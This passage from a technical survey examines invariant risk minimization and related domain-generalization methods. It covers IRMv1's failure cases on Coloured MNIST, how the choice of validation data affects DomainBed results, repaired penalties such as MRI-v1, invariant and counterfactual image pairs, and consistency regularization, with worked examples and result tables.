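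If this holds at two values of β, both parts must be zero. The second part is zero if a = b, as intended, but also if a + b = 1.25. The first case leads to the trivial predictor (a = b = 0) and the digit rule (a = b = 0.8). The second leads to two more solutions, one of which is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. This predictor depends on colour and still passes the IRMv1 test at every value of β. It also has a lower training loss than the digit rule, so IRMv1 selects it:

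| Predictor | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, and raising the penalty weight λ makes this worse. Adding more environments with β below 0.28 does not change the result.

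The damage is limited because all three predictors in the table follow the digit when the two bits disagree, so they have the same 90% accuracy and differ only in their confidence. Repeating the algebra with other noise levels also shows that, among predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically, the unwanted solutions exist only if the digit disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time. The original Coloured MNIST has 25% label noise, which is well above this threshold.

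Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on coloured digits with 100 random settings per method. On the original version, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the version with the more reliable digit, the algebra had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM, but the two were about equal. IRMv1's disadvantage was more visible when the network processed shape and colour separately.

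Sampling error also causes problems. Every correlation in a small dataset is slightly off, so no predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRMv1 finds the digit rule and changed the probabilities by at most 0.005. With an unlimited penalty, the solution became the predictor that always outputs 0. A useful λ must therefore be large but not too large, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

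Even exact invariance does not guarantee the best predictor. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features that each have a stable relation to the label, but no predictor can use both and remain invariant. The first feature is informative more often in the training environments than in some other environments. IRM picks it because it gives the lower training loss, although the second feature would have been better in the worst case.

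### When the causal features settle the label

The label noise in Coloured MNIST helps ideal IRM too. Without it, the digit determines the label, so colour adds nothing once the digit is known. A representation that keeps both then has the same average label in every environment for each combination of digit and colour, and satisfies the constraint just as well as the digit alone. The same holds for most photographs, where the object determines the label.

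The extra feature would be harmless if the classifier ignored it, but the constraint doesn't force it to. Let s be +1 or −1 according to the shape, which always matches the label, and let b be +1 or −1 according to the background, which usually does. The sign of s and the sign of s + 0.5b both give the correct label for every image in every training environment. If a new environment has more extreme backgrounds, with b equal to +3 or −3, the second rule is wrong whenever the background disagrees with the shape.

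For this situation, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) adds a second preference, for the predictor whose representation carries the least information among those that satisfy the constraint and fit the data. If the classes are balanced and the background matches the label 90% of the time, s has an entropy of 1 bit and s + 0.5b has about 1.47 bits, so the method selects s. In a network, the variance of the representation can be used in place of its entropy.

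This works only if the background predicts the labels imperfectly. In Waterbird-100, where every training waterbird is on water, the background also fits all the labels with a single bit, so a preference for less information doesn't favour the bird over the background.

### How much data each method needs

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared the number of training examples that IRM and ERM need. The result depends on how the nuisance feature becomes associated with the label.

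Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes between environments, both methods approach the same predictor. To come within ν of the lowest possible risk with probability 1 − δ, it is enough for ERM to have

(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L is a bound on the loss and |H| is the number of candidate predictors. For large |H|, the bound for IRM has a 4 in place of the 2. IRM therefore needs slightly more data by this measure and gains nothing from it.

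However, ERM approaches the wrong predictor if the nuisance feature is an effect of the label, like the colour in Coloured MNIST, or if a hidden common cause (a confounder) influences both. More data from the same environments doesn't correct this. For linear and polynomial models with sufficiently varied environments, IRM approaches the right predictor. It needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, where ε is the penalty that the program allows, and its distance from that predictor is proportional to √ε, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as much data. The number of environments must also grow, roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions n for linear models and to nᵖ for polynomials of degree p.

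Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on four versions of Coloured MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. The two methods performed about equally on the version where the researchers linked colour to label by selecting which images to keep and added no label noise. IRM did better on the other three: the original version, one with a confounder, and one that combined both mechanisms. The confounded version was the hardest. IRM's error rate there was 45%, barely better than guessing, and ERM's was 70%.

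### DomainBed and the choice of validation data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, published the most influential negative result. Their *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that runs every method with the same networks, datasets and random search for settings. The first release compared ERM with eight methods designed for new environments. With settings chosen by in-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over seven datasets, matching or beating the alternatives. It also beat the results that earlier papers had reported for other methods. Its accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 41.2% on DomainNet (a large collection of photographs, drawings and other styles) to 98.0% on rotated MNIST digits.

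One explanation for IRM's failure to win on DomainBed is that the datasets suit ERM. Ahuja and colleagues argue this in a supplement written as a dialogue between two students. People labelled most of the images by looking at them, so the relation between image and label is nearly the same in every environment. This is close to covariate shift, where the paper's theory predicts no clear winner. The same argument implies that IRM may have little to offer on many ordinary image collections.

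Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew a second conclusion, that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. As *SAND-mask* (2021) describes, DomainBed offers three rules:

- In-domain validation holds back 20% of the data from each training environment and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on it.
- Leave-one-out validation trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for each.
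- Oracle validation uses data from the test environment.

DomainBed recommends that researchers label oracle results clearly. In-domain validation can mislead too. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that networks with high validation accuracy often do poorly in the test environment, and attributes this to the spurious correlation, which is also present in the validation data.

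In Coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses colour scores about 85% on in-domain validation data, while one that uses the digit scores 75%. Selecting λ by in-domain validation therefore rules out any setting that succeeds in removing colour. Leave-one-out validation does no better with the two original training environments, because colour predicts the label more accurately than the digit in both.

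*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps in-domain validation as the fair basis for comparison, but questions whether it is the best way to choose a model. Selecting for worst-group accuracy can work much better than selecting for average accuracy, but it requires group labels, which IRM was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why IRM scores 66.9%, 52% or 11.8% on the same task

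The choice of validation data explains most of the disagreement about IRM on Coloured MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the reversed test environment. Kamath and colleagues confirm that this was an oracle result, because the original team trained many networks with random settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments. The team chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, which made the comparison uneven.

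DomainBed scores of about 52% are averages over three runs, each with a different environment held out. When the reversed environment is in the training data, colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so even ERM learns the digit and scores about 75%. When the reversed environment is the test, a network that relies on colour scores 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, so a score near 52% is consistent with success in two runs and failure in the third.

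The lowest figure, 11.8%, comes from a linear classifier using features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The classifier was validated in-domain and tested only on the reversed environment, where a pure colour rule would score 10%. The features and classifier differ from those in the original experiment, so the validation rule may not account for the whole gap, but it is enough by itself to produce a score this low. A developer with only the training environments should expect a score closer to 11.8% than to the 66.9% that IRMv1 can reach if someone already knows the answer.

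### Repairs to the penalty

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, argue that IRMv1 is flawed because it compares environments only indirectly. For squared error, IRMv1 requires the average of output times label to equal the average squared output within each environment. Both averages can change between environments, so the requirement does not force either one to match across them.

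Their alternative reverses the roles of output and label. IRM asks for the same average label given the output, whereas their principle, MRI, asks for the same average output given the label. The practical version, MRI-v1, only requires the average of output times label to be equal across environments. In the two-bit example with a digit that is wrong 10% of the time, this average is

a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1),

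which is the same at two values of β only if a = b. The colour-dependent solution that misled IRMv1 is gone. For linear predictors, the requirement is itself linear, so training has a single optimum to find. Huh and Baidya prove that it removes all nuisance features if there are more environments than nuisance features and they are sufficiently varied. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they do not need Gaussian noise, but the number of environments is the same.

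MRI-v1 requires a stronger assumption than IRM, that the mix of labels and the distribution of the causal features are the same in every environment. The three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues violates this assumption because the variance of Y changes between environments. In that example, MRI-v1 requires a rule aX₁ + bX₂ to satisfy a + 2b = 0, which excludes the correct rule, "predict X₁". MRI-v1 can therefore complement IRM but cannot replace it everywhere.

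Huh and Baidya compared the methods on Coloured MNIST, on a second version with a more reliable digit, and on their own Shape-Texture images, in which the coarse pattern is the causal feature and the fine pattern the nuisance. They also tried two ways of enforcing each requirement. One is the usual fixed penalty. The other, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds a term that builds up for as long as the network violates the requirement, so the penalty itself can stay moderate. Test accuracies were as follows:

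| Method | Coloured MNIST | More reliable digit | Shape-Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| IRMv1, fixed penalty | 23% | 52% | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 91% | 77% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 90% | 86% |
| ERM, nuisance feature made random | 74% | 94% | 86% |

Much of the improvement on the digits comes from the better optimiser, since IRMv1 gains 43 points on Coloured MNIST with no change to its principle. With the fixed penalty, IRMv1 often predicted 0 for every image. MRI-v1 is clearly more accurate only on Shape-Texture, where it also beat the information-bottleneck method. On the digits its advantage is a lower loss, 0.29 against 0.47 for IRMv1 in the version with the more reliable digit. Neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 did significantly better than ERM on two collections of real photographs, VLCS and Terra Incognita (camera-trap pictures).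 Huh and Baidya suggest that this is because the environments in those collections overlap too little.

Other repairs address the problem that a large network can satisfy the penalty by memorising its training images. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) restricts the network to a small subset of its weights during IRM training, leaving less room for nuisance features. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) computes the penalty on artificial shifts that go beyond the differences between the training environments. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is a Total Variation Model*, interpret the squared gradient as one form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes. They propose a form that uses absolute values, which avoids leaving small violations almost unpenalised, as squaring does. None of these changes supplies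 the information that is missing when the environments agree about a nuisance feature. Artificial shifts come closest, but they extend differences already in the data.

### Captions that leave out the background

Chen, Xiao and colleagues, in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, apply the idea to CLIP. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and training pulls the two outputs together for an image and its own caption and pushes them apart for mismatched captions. Chen and colleagues add a further stage of training with edited captions:

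1. A language model extracts the main object and the setting or style from each caption in a large web collection.
2. The program deletes the words for setting and style, so that "a dog in the forest" might become "a dog".
3. It swaps these shortened captions between images of the same class.
4. It trains CLIP on the edited captions and the original ones together.

The ideal form of this training is provably equivalent to IRM under certain assumptions. The proof assumes, among other things, that CLIP's features separate into a part for the class and a part for the environment, which is much of what one would want to establish.

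In a comparison on five image collections, plain IRM averaged 71.6% and ERM 71.8%, so DomainBed's earlier result still held. The version of CLIP with the extra training averaged 88.0%. Most of its lead over ERM comes from CLIP's much larger pretraining, so a fairer baseline is the same kind of model without the extra training. That baseline averaged 84.6%, which is 3.4 points lower. The extra training raised accuracy from 75.1% to 83.3% on VLCS and from 87.6% to 91.8% on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts.

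An intermediate version that used the class names but did not mix captions across environments averaged 86.4%, so about half of the gain came from cleaner class captions. Environment information added four points on NICO++ but only 0.2 on Office-Home, a collection of household objects.

The gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because the method had a good deal of information about the test. Chen and colleagues matched their list of classes to the benchmarks' categories, seeded their list of environments with the benchmarks' own labels, such as "cartoon" and "sketch", and adjusted training when accuracy on new environments stopped improving. The method also depends on captions naming the background, and few captions would mention JPEG compression.

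### Shortcuts in text

The most favourable recent evidence for IRMv1 itself comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. Each task had two training environments, where a shortcut such as an inserted word correlated with the label to different degrees, and a test environment, where the correlation was reversed. The correlation arose because the label caused the shortcut, because a hidden cause affected both, or because of how the examples were selected.

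IRMv1 beat ERM in the test environment by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of task and mechanism, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data. The largest gain, from 14.7% to 72.8%, was on film genres with inserted words. According to the earlier theory, these conditions suit IRM because there is one main shortcut, its strength differs between the environments, and the classes stay balanced.

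Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy in the reversed environment, so these are oracle results as well. Their evidence on hidden common causes is also inconsistent. IRMv1 beats ERM in the main results, but in the search for λ, ERM beats IRMv1 at every λ they tried, in all 12 combinations of task and label noise.

Results from the same search are consistent with the argument about causal features that determine the label. When Grunenwald and colleagues added no label noise to the news task with inserted words, ERM scored 80.7% and IRMv1 scored between 67.7% and 80.9%, depending on λ. With 25% label noise, ERM fell to 30.9%, while IRMv1 at its usual λ of 100 scored 80.5%. The words of a news article usually make its topic clear, so when no noise was added, ERM could do well without the shortcut and IRMv1 had little to correct.

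Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. In short biographies, gender is correlated with profession, and Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the data to strengthen that correlation in the training set and reverse it in the test set. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. In film reviews, they inserted one actor's name mostly into positive reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. With λ = 10, accuracy over all test conditions combined was slightly higher than with ERM, but the classifier still relied heavily on the names.

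## What makes two images an invariant pair

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) calls two pictures of the same bird, one in front of a lake and one in front of a forest, an invariant pair. These pictures can expose a link between background and label that comparing training environments would miss because it is the same in all of them. Other examples in the paper are cars of the same model photographed from different angles, and similar tissue samples from one patient under different microscopes.

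### The definitions

The formal definitions come from an earlier version of the paper. They start with the *optimally robust classifier* h\*, which has the lowest risk in its worst environment:

h\* = argmin over h of max over e in 𝓔 of Eₑ[ℓ(h(x), y)]

The set 𝓔 contains every environment the classifier might encounter, including those absent from the training data. An *invariant pair* is two different inputs x and x′ with h\*(x) = h\*(x′).

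A *counterfactual pair* comes from a structural causal model. Let u be the random causes behind an image, such as which bird appeared and in what pose. In environment e, a function fₑ turns these causes into features, and a function g turns the features into pixels. The pair is x = g(fₑ(u)) and x′ = g(fₑ′(u)), with the same u but different environments. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with two pictures of Aladdin that differ in his wealth.

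Nobody can check directly whether two images form an invariant pair, because that depends on h\*, the classifier that training is meant to find. But a developer can make a counterfactual pair, or something close to one, so it is useful to know when counterfactual pairs are also invariant pairs.

### The proof

Bai and colleagues prove that they are, under four premises:

- Environments differ only in features that are not ancestors of the label, where an ancestor is a direct or indirect cause. The ancestors, and the rule that produces the label from them, are the same everywhere.
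- The same process turns features into pixels in every environment.
- The loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, so its average has at most one minimum.
- For any value of the other features, some environment produces that value almost exclusively.

Write z for the ancestors of the label and n for the remaining features, which are the nuisance features here. The argument has four steps:

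1. Fix z. The average loss from giving the answer α is φ(α) = E[ℓ(α, y) | z]. Because the loss is strictly convex, a single answer c minimises φ.
2. A classifier that answers c whatever the value of n has the same risk in every environment.
3. Suppose another classifier gives a different answer v for some value of n. Then φ(v) is greater than φ(c), and an environment that produces mostly that value gives this classifier a higher risk. So h\* must answer c for every n.
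4. The two members of a counterfactual pair have the same u, and no environment changes how z arises from u. They therefore have the same z, and h\* gives them the same answer.

In Coloured MNIST, for example, a digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1 with probability 0.75, so the best prediction under squared error is c = 0.75, with an average loss of 0.19. In an environment where all digits are green, a classifier that predicts 0.9 for red digits and 0.5 for green ones has an average loss of 0.25 on digits from 5 to 9.

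The proof assumes that the nuisance value n is independent of the label given z. Colour in Coloured MNIST violates this assumption, because it depends on the final label and not only on the digit. The conclusion still holds, because step 3 requires only some environments in which n does not depend on the label.

### Testing the premises

The premise that only non-ancestors shift is strong, because it requires even the distribution of causal features to stay the same across environments. The three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues violates it, because the variance of the cause X₁ differs between environments. PACS also violates it, at least in part, since a cartoonist changes the shape of a dog as well as the texture of its coat.

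If only the mix changes, and the label still has the same probabilities given each value of z, the rule "answer c" is still optimally robust, but it may not be the only such rule. If the worst environment contains only hard cases, for example, an optimal classifier could answer easy cases slightly wrongly, and differently for different backgrounds, without raising its worst-case risk. The later version of *GRIT* drops this premise and assumes only that the label has the same distribution given certain stable features. It accounts separately for changes in how common those features are. Neither version covers a change in the relation between the features and the label, as when two hospitals use different thresholds for diagnosing the same disease.

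Coloured MNIST shows that the premise about extreme environments also matters. Suppose 𝓔 contained only the two training environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. The optimally robust classifier h\* under cross-entropy would then use colour, relying on it as much as the 80% environment justifies. For a high digit, it would give the label 1 a probability of 92% in red and 43% in green, so the two coloured versions would not be an invariant pair. Adding the test environment, where colour agrees 10% of the time, makes h\* ignore colour, because an equal mixture of the 10% and 90% environments contains no link between colour and label. A developer who declares the two versions an invariant pair is therefore claiming something about environments outside the training data.

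The proof also assumes that the image reveals the causal features. If equal numbers of cats and dogs are photographed in daylight or in complete darkness, the worst environment is all darkness, where no classifier can do better than give each animal a probability of 50%. A classifier that does this in darkness and gives the right animal 99% in daylight is optimally robust, yet it gives different answers for a day picture and a night picture of the same cat. So two images are not a reliable invariant pair if the nuisance change between them hides the object.

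### Two images of the same class

Taken literally, the definition of an invariant pair is very broad. If the bird fully determines the label, h\* assigns probability 1 to the waterbird label for every waterbird, so any two waterbirds form an invariant pair. They are not a counterfactual pair, because they differ in beak, plumage and many other identifying features. A training method that treated all these differences as nuisance could discard the features it needs.

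Pairs of this kind also add little information beyond the labels. In Waterbird-100, every training waterbird is on water, so a classifier that detects only water puts any two of them in the same class. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen avoid this problem by grouping images by identity as well as class. To detect glasses, they put photographs of one person with glasses in one group and photographs of the same person without glasses in another.

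Some datasets do not record which object each image shows, and the same object may not appear in two environments. For these cases, *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) tries to learn which images from different environments have similar causal features. It also proves, within its causal model, that the causal features do not satisfy the common requirement that features have the same distribution across environments within each class. For example, if the waterbirds in one country are mostly ducks and those in another are mostly gulls, the distribution of features that accurately describe the birds should differ between the countries.

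### Ordinary augmentation

Data augmentation adds cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the training images. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) interprets it as interventions on style features, which break the association between those features and the label. An image and its altered copy can therefore be a counterfactual pair, but training with ordinary augmentation discards the link between them and treats each as a separate example. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen keep the link by using the original image's index as the identity of both.

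An alteration can preserve the label and still change more than nuisance features. Turning a 6 upside down makes it look like a 9. In a task with ten digit classes, the two images need different answers, but in Coloured MNIST both belong to the high digits, so h\* gives them the same answer. Even there, the rotation changes the shape that the classifier uses to recognise the digit. Bai and colleagues state a stricter condition for augmentations, which must leave the stable features themselves unchanged. They note that giving both images the same label does not guarantee this.

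### Edits that change the label

The word "counterfactual" has almost the opposite meaning in work on counterfactually augmented data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to revise texts so that a different label applied, while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one changes the causal feature but not the genre. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised texts did badly on the other set, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

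Such edits show which change is enough to alter the label. A network that learned to give both versions the same answer would learn to ignore the causal feature. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) notes that the early work drew only loosely on causal ideas, and studies a simple linear model to clarify the mechanism.

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried both kinds of edit on images. For one, they removed the object, filled the gap to match the background, and trained the network to lower the probability of the original class. For the other, they kept the object and its label but scrambled the background pixels. They tested on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, and on versions with backgrounds from another class:

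| Added to ordinary training | Original images | Background from another class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 47.5% |
| Images with the object removed | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Images with a scrambled background | 83.5% | 53.3% |
| Both | 81.2% | 54.2% |

Scrambling the background raised accuracy more, but removing the object made predictions depend less on the background. When the background was replaced with one from another class, the ordinary network's predicted probability for that class rose by 10.1 percentage points. The rise was 7.4 points for the network trained on images with the object removed and 9.2 for the one trained on images with scrambled backgrounds. Chang and colleagues used the edited images as separate examples, so these results do not measure the effect of pairing them.

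Label-changing edits are not available for every task. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) points out that an editor can change the label in object classification by adding or removing the object, but may have no comparable edit when the task is to identify a whole scene.

### Whether the image causes the label

Bai and colleagues' proof treats the ancestors of the label as its causal features. This suits a picture that a person labelled by eye, because the shape of the beak in the image helps to cause the label "waterbird". But if the label means the bird's true species, the beak's shape is an effect of the label. Under the proof's premises, environments could then change the beak's shape, and h\* could not use it. Habitat, which influences what species live in a place, could count as a causal feature instead.

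Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen regard image classification as typically *anticausal*, meaning that it predicts a cause from its effects. They see two obstacles to applying standard causal methods, which protect a predictor against interventions on any of its inputs. First, the image is an effect of the class. Second, protection against every possible change is unnecessary, since a bird with a different beak may be a different bird. Their model therefore defines causal features as those that outside interventions cannot affect, so the distribution of these features stays fixed for each class and identity.

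The proof about pairs can be adapted to this reading because it does not depend on ancestry. It also works if z stands for features whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every environment, as long as environments can set the other features freely. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) defines "robust features" this way, in a model where the label causes the features. "Causal feature" then covers both causes of a human label and effects of a true class.

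The adapted version requires a fixed mix of classes. Suppose that waterbirds are twice as likely as landbirds to produce a certain blurred outline. The probability that the outline is a waterbird is then 67% where the two classes are equally common, but 18% where only a tenth of the birds are waterbirds. The best answer for the outline therefore depends on the class mix, but a change in the background alone is no reason to answer differently.

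### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines invariance as a property of a predictor rather than of a pair. Let Z be the information that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if changing z to any other value leaves the prediction f(X(z)) unchanged, except in cases of probability zero. The definition does not involve an optimally robust classifier, so it leaves open whether an invariant predictor is also accurate in new environments.

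The two main examples are about text. In the first, readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label, and the nuisance is the review's sentiment. In the second, a film reviewer forms an opinion before writing the review, so the star rating causes the text, and the nuisance is the film's genre. In both cases, the nuisance can be associated with the label through a hidden common cause (confounding) or through how the data were selected.

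Without counterfactual pairs, nobody can observe X(z) and X(z′) together. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a statistical condition that every invariant predictor satisfies, and that ordinary data can test:

| Causal structure | Predictions must be independent of Z |
|---|---|
| Label causes input | within each class |
| Input causes label, with confounding but no selection | overall |
| Input causes label, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | within each class |

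"Purely spurious" means that, once Z is known, the part of the input that Z does not affect contains all the information about the label.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Let W and Z be two independent coin flips that are both visible in an image, and let a predictor report whether they match. Its output is independent of Z, yet changing Z always reverses it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves more generally that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing Z alters the outcome. Real pairs allow a direct test of whether the prediction changes, at least for the changes they contain.

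The link between invariance and accuracy in new environments depends on the same causal structure. If the label causes the input, an invariant predictor uses only features whose distribution within each class is fixed. Its predictions for each class then have the same distribution in every environment, so its risk can change only if the class proportions change. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies this reasoning to data from several sources with different label proportions.

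Invariance gives less protection if the input causes the label and a hidden factor affects both the label and the nuisance. Suppose that long book reviews are helpful 90% of the time and short ones 10%, while for clothing reviews the figures are reversed. If 80% of the training reviews are about books, the rule "long reviews are helpful" is right 74% of the time. If only 20% of reviews are about books after deployment, the rule is right 26% of the time, even though it ignores sentiment. Veitch and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the hidden factor's effect on the label adds to the text's effect. Under this and their other conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor in the new environment.

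An invariant predictor may still be worse than one that uses the nuisance, because invariance excludes some features that depend on Z but have a useful relation to the label in every environment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. It does if the association is purely spurious in the stronger sense that those features contain no useful information, and if every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

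Their experiments on product reviews suggest that causal structure matters. In data where the label causes the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a nuisance signal. Training with the within-class condition reduced the share of predictions that changed with the signal to 1.4%, while the best result with the overall condition was 2.8%, with reduced accuracy. In another test where the label causes the text, they swapped positive and negative adjectives, and enforcing the overall condition made the classifier more sensitive to the swap than ordinary training did.

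### Hard cases

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant. Under this definition, the answer depends on 𝓔, so someone must first decide where the classifier will be used. Suppose we have a photograph of a grey elephant and a copy in which the elephant is pink. If 𝓔 includes toys, cartoons and painted statues in any colour, h\* ignores colour and the two images are an invariant pair. If 𝓔 includes only cameras in a game reserve, grey is useful evidence in every environment, for instance when the animal's outline is unclear. Pink elephants never occur there, so the formula for h\* does not determine its output on the copy.

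Habitat is a harder case, because it can be real evidence of a bird's species. Suppose two equally common species look alike, but one has 90% of its members in marshes and 10% in woods, and the other has the reverse. In a blurred photograph, the bird's shape alone gives a 60% probability that it is the marsh species. A marsh background raises that probability to 93%. If a developer pairs the photograph with a copy set in a wood and requires the model to give the same answer for both, the model can't use the habitat evidence, and the probability returns to 60%.

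That may be right for a classifier that will also see zoo photographs or birds pasted onto new backgrounds, but wrong for an app that people use on walks in the region where the data came from. Veitch and colleagues say that whether such a dependence is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement". If habitat influences which species is present, it is also an ancestor of the true label, so the original form of Bai and colleagues' proof does not cover this pair.

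Bai and colleagues accept repeated measurements as an invariant pair if the state that determines the label stays fixed and only the measurement changes. Two X-rays of one patient taken minutes apart on different machines may meet this condition, but X-rays taken a week apart may not, because the disease can progress or heal. If one machine is too coarse to show a small tumour, a good classifier should be less certain about that machine's image, as with the cat in darkness.

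Whether two images share a label also depends on where the label comes from. A biopsy result applies to both images if the disease has not changed. A radiologist's reading is based on one image, and the same radiologist might read the other differently. The choice of machine may also be evidence of illness, if staff use a portable scanner for patients too sick to move. Pairing the images removes this evidence, which is sensible if the hospital's practice could change.

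### What a pair leaves undecided

In each of these cases, someone decides what should not matter, then makes a pair that trains the network to ignore it. Bai and colleagues state that agreement between paired observations is not enough to identify a causal graph. A classifier that gives every image the same answer agrees on every pair, so labels are still needed to learn which of the remaining features are useful.

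The features that paired images share can include nuisance features. Suppose a developer cuts out all waterbirds with one program and all landbirds with another, then pastes each bird onto both water and land. The pairs discourage the network from using the background. But if each program leaves its own traces around the birds' edges, those traces are the same in both images of a pair and predict the label perfectly, so the network can use them and still give both images the same prediction.

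## Penalising a network for answering differently within a pair

Adding the second image of an invariant pair to the training set, as ordinary augmentation does, loses the link between the two images. A *consistency penalty* keeps that link by adding a term to the training loss that grows when the network responds differently to the two images. With λ as the weight of the penalty, the program minimises

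average loss + λ · (difference in response within pairs).

Some methods compare the network's internal features for each pair, while others compare only its average loss over a whole environment.

### How far a penalty shrinks the nuisance feature

The three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues shows the effect in numbers. X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and at s = 1 every noise term has variance 1. Suppose that the two members of a pair have the same X₁ and Y but different values of X₂. A rule aX₁ + bX₂ then gives them predictions that differ by b times the difference in X₂. A penalty on the squared difference in predictions adds k·b² to the loss, where k is λ times the mean squared difference in X₂ within pairs. The program minimises

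(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b² + k·b².

The best a is 1 − b, and with that value the minimum is at b = 1/(2 + k):

| k | Weight b on X₂ | Mean squared error in training | Change in prediction if X₂ rises by one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 100,000 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 10,000 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

No finite penalty removes X₂ completely. Starting from b = 0, a small increase in b lowers the error in proportion to b, while the penalty rises only in proportion to b², so a little reliance on X₂ always pays. (Projection methods avoid this remainder by deleting the directions in which pairs differ.)

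The pairs matter as much as λ. If X₂ differs by only 0.1 within pairs, reaching k = 8 takes a λ of 800.

Adding the altered examples to the training set works like a weak penalty in this model. Suppose the changes to X₂ are random and independent of everything else, with mean zero and mean square v. Adding one altered copy of each example then has the same effect as setting k = v/2. More copies raise k towards v but never beyond it, whereas a developer who uses the penalty can raise λ as far as necessary.

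Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, prove that a penalty also makes better use of limited data in linear regression. Take N examples with d inputs and label noise of variance σ². Let the altered copies differ from the originals in d_aug independent directions, none of which affects the correct answer. With an unlimited penalty, the expected excess error is

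(d − d_aug) · σ²/N.

With pooling, the excess error is (d − d_aug + d′) · σ²/N, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the alterations. The penalty removes the altered directions from the problem, whereas pooling still estimates a coefficient for each of them. One of the paper's simulations had 30 inputs, 50 examples and noise of variance 1. If the copies differ in 25 directions, the excess error is 0.1 with the penalty and, by the formula above, between 0.1 and 0.6 with pooling.

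An unlimited penalty is harmful if the copies also differ in something that affects the correct answer. In a second simulation, the copies differed in 24 directions, but only 20 could vary without affecting the correct answer, and the best λ was 3.2.

### Equal average risk

Richter, Rigana and Wit (2025), in *Neural Causal Regularization*, require only that the network do equally well on average in two training environments. The home page of their *Neural Causal Regularization* software library gives the penalty as the absolute difference between the two risks, so the objective is

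(R₁ + R₂)/2 + λ · |R₁ − R₂|.

The library's *Theoretical Background* page instead gives the variance of the risks, which for two environments is (R₁ − R₂)²/4. That would make the method the same as V-REx, the variance penalty from risk extrapolation. Penalising the absolute difference can close the gap between the risks entirely at a finite λ, while penalising the squared difference usually leaves some of it. On three versions of Coloured MNIST, Richter and colleagues found their method more accurate outside the training distribution than both ERM and the variance penalty.

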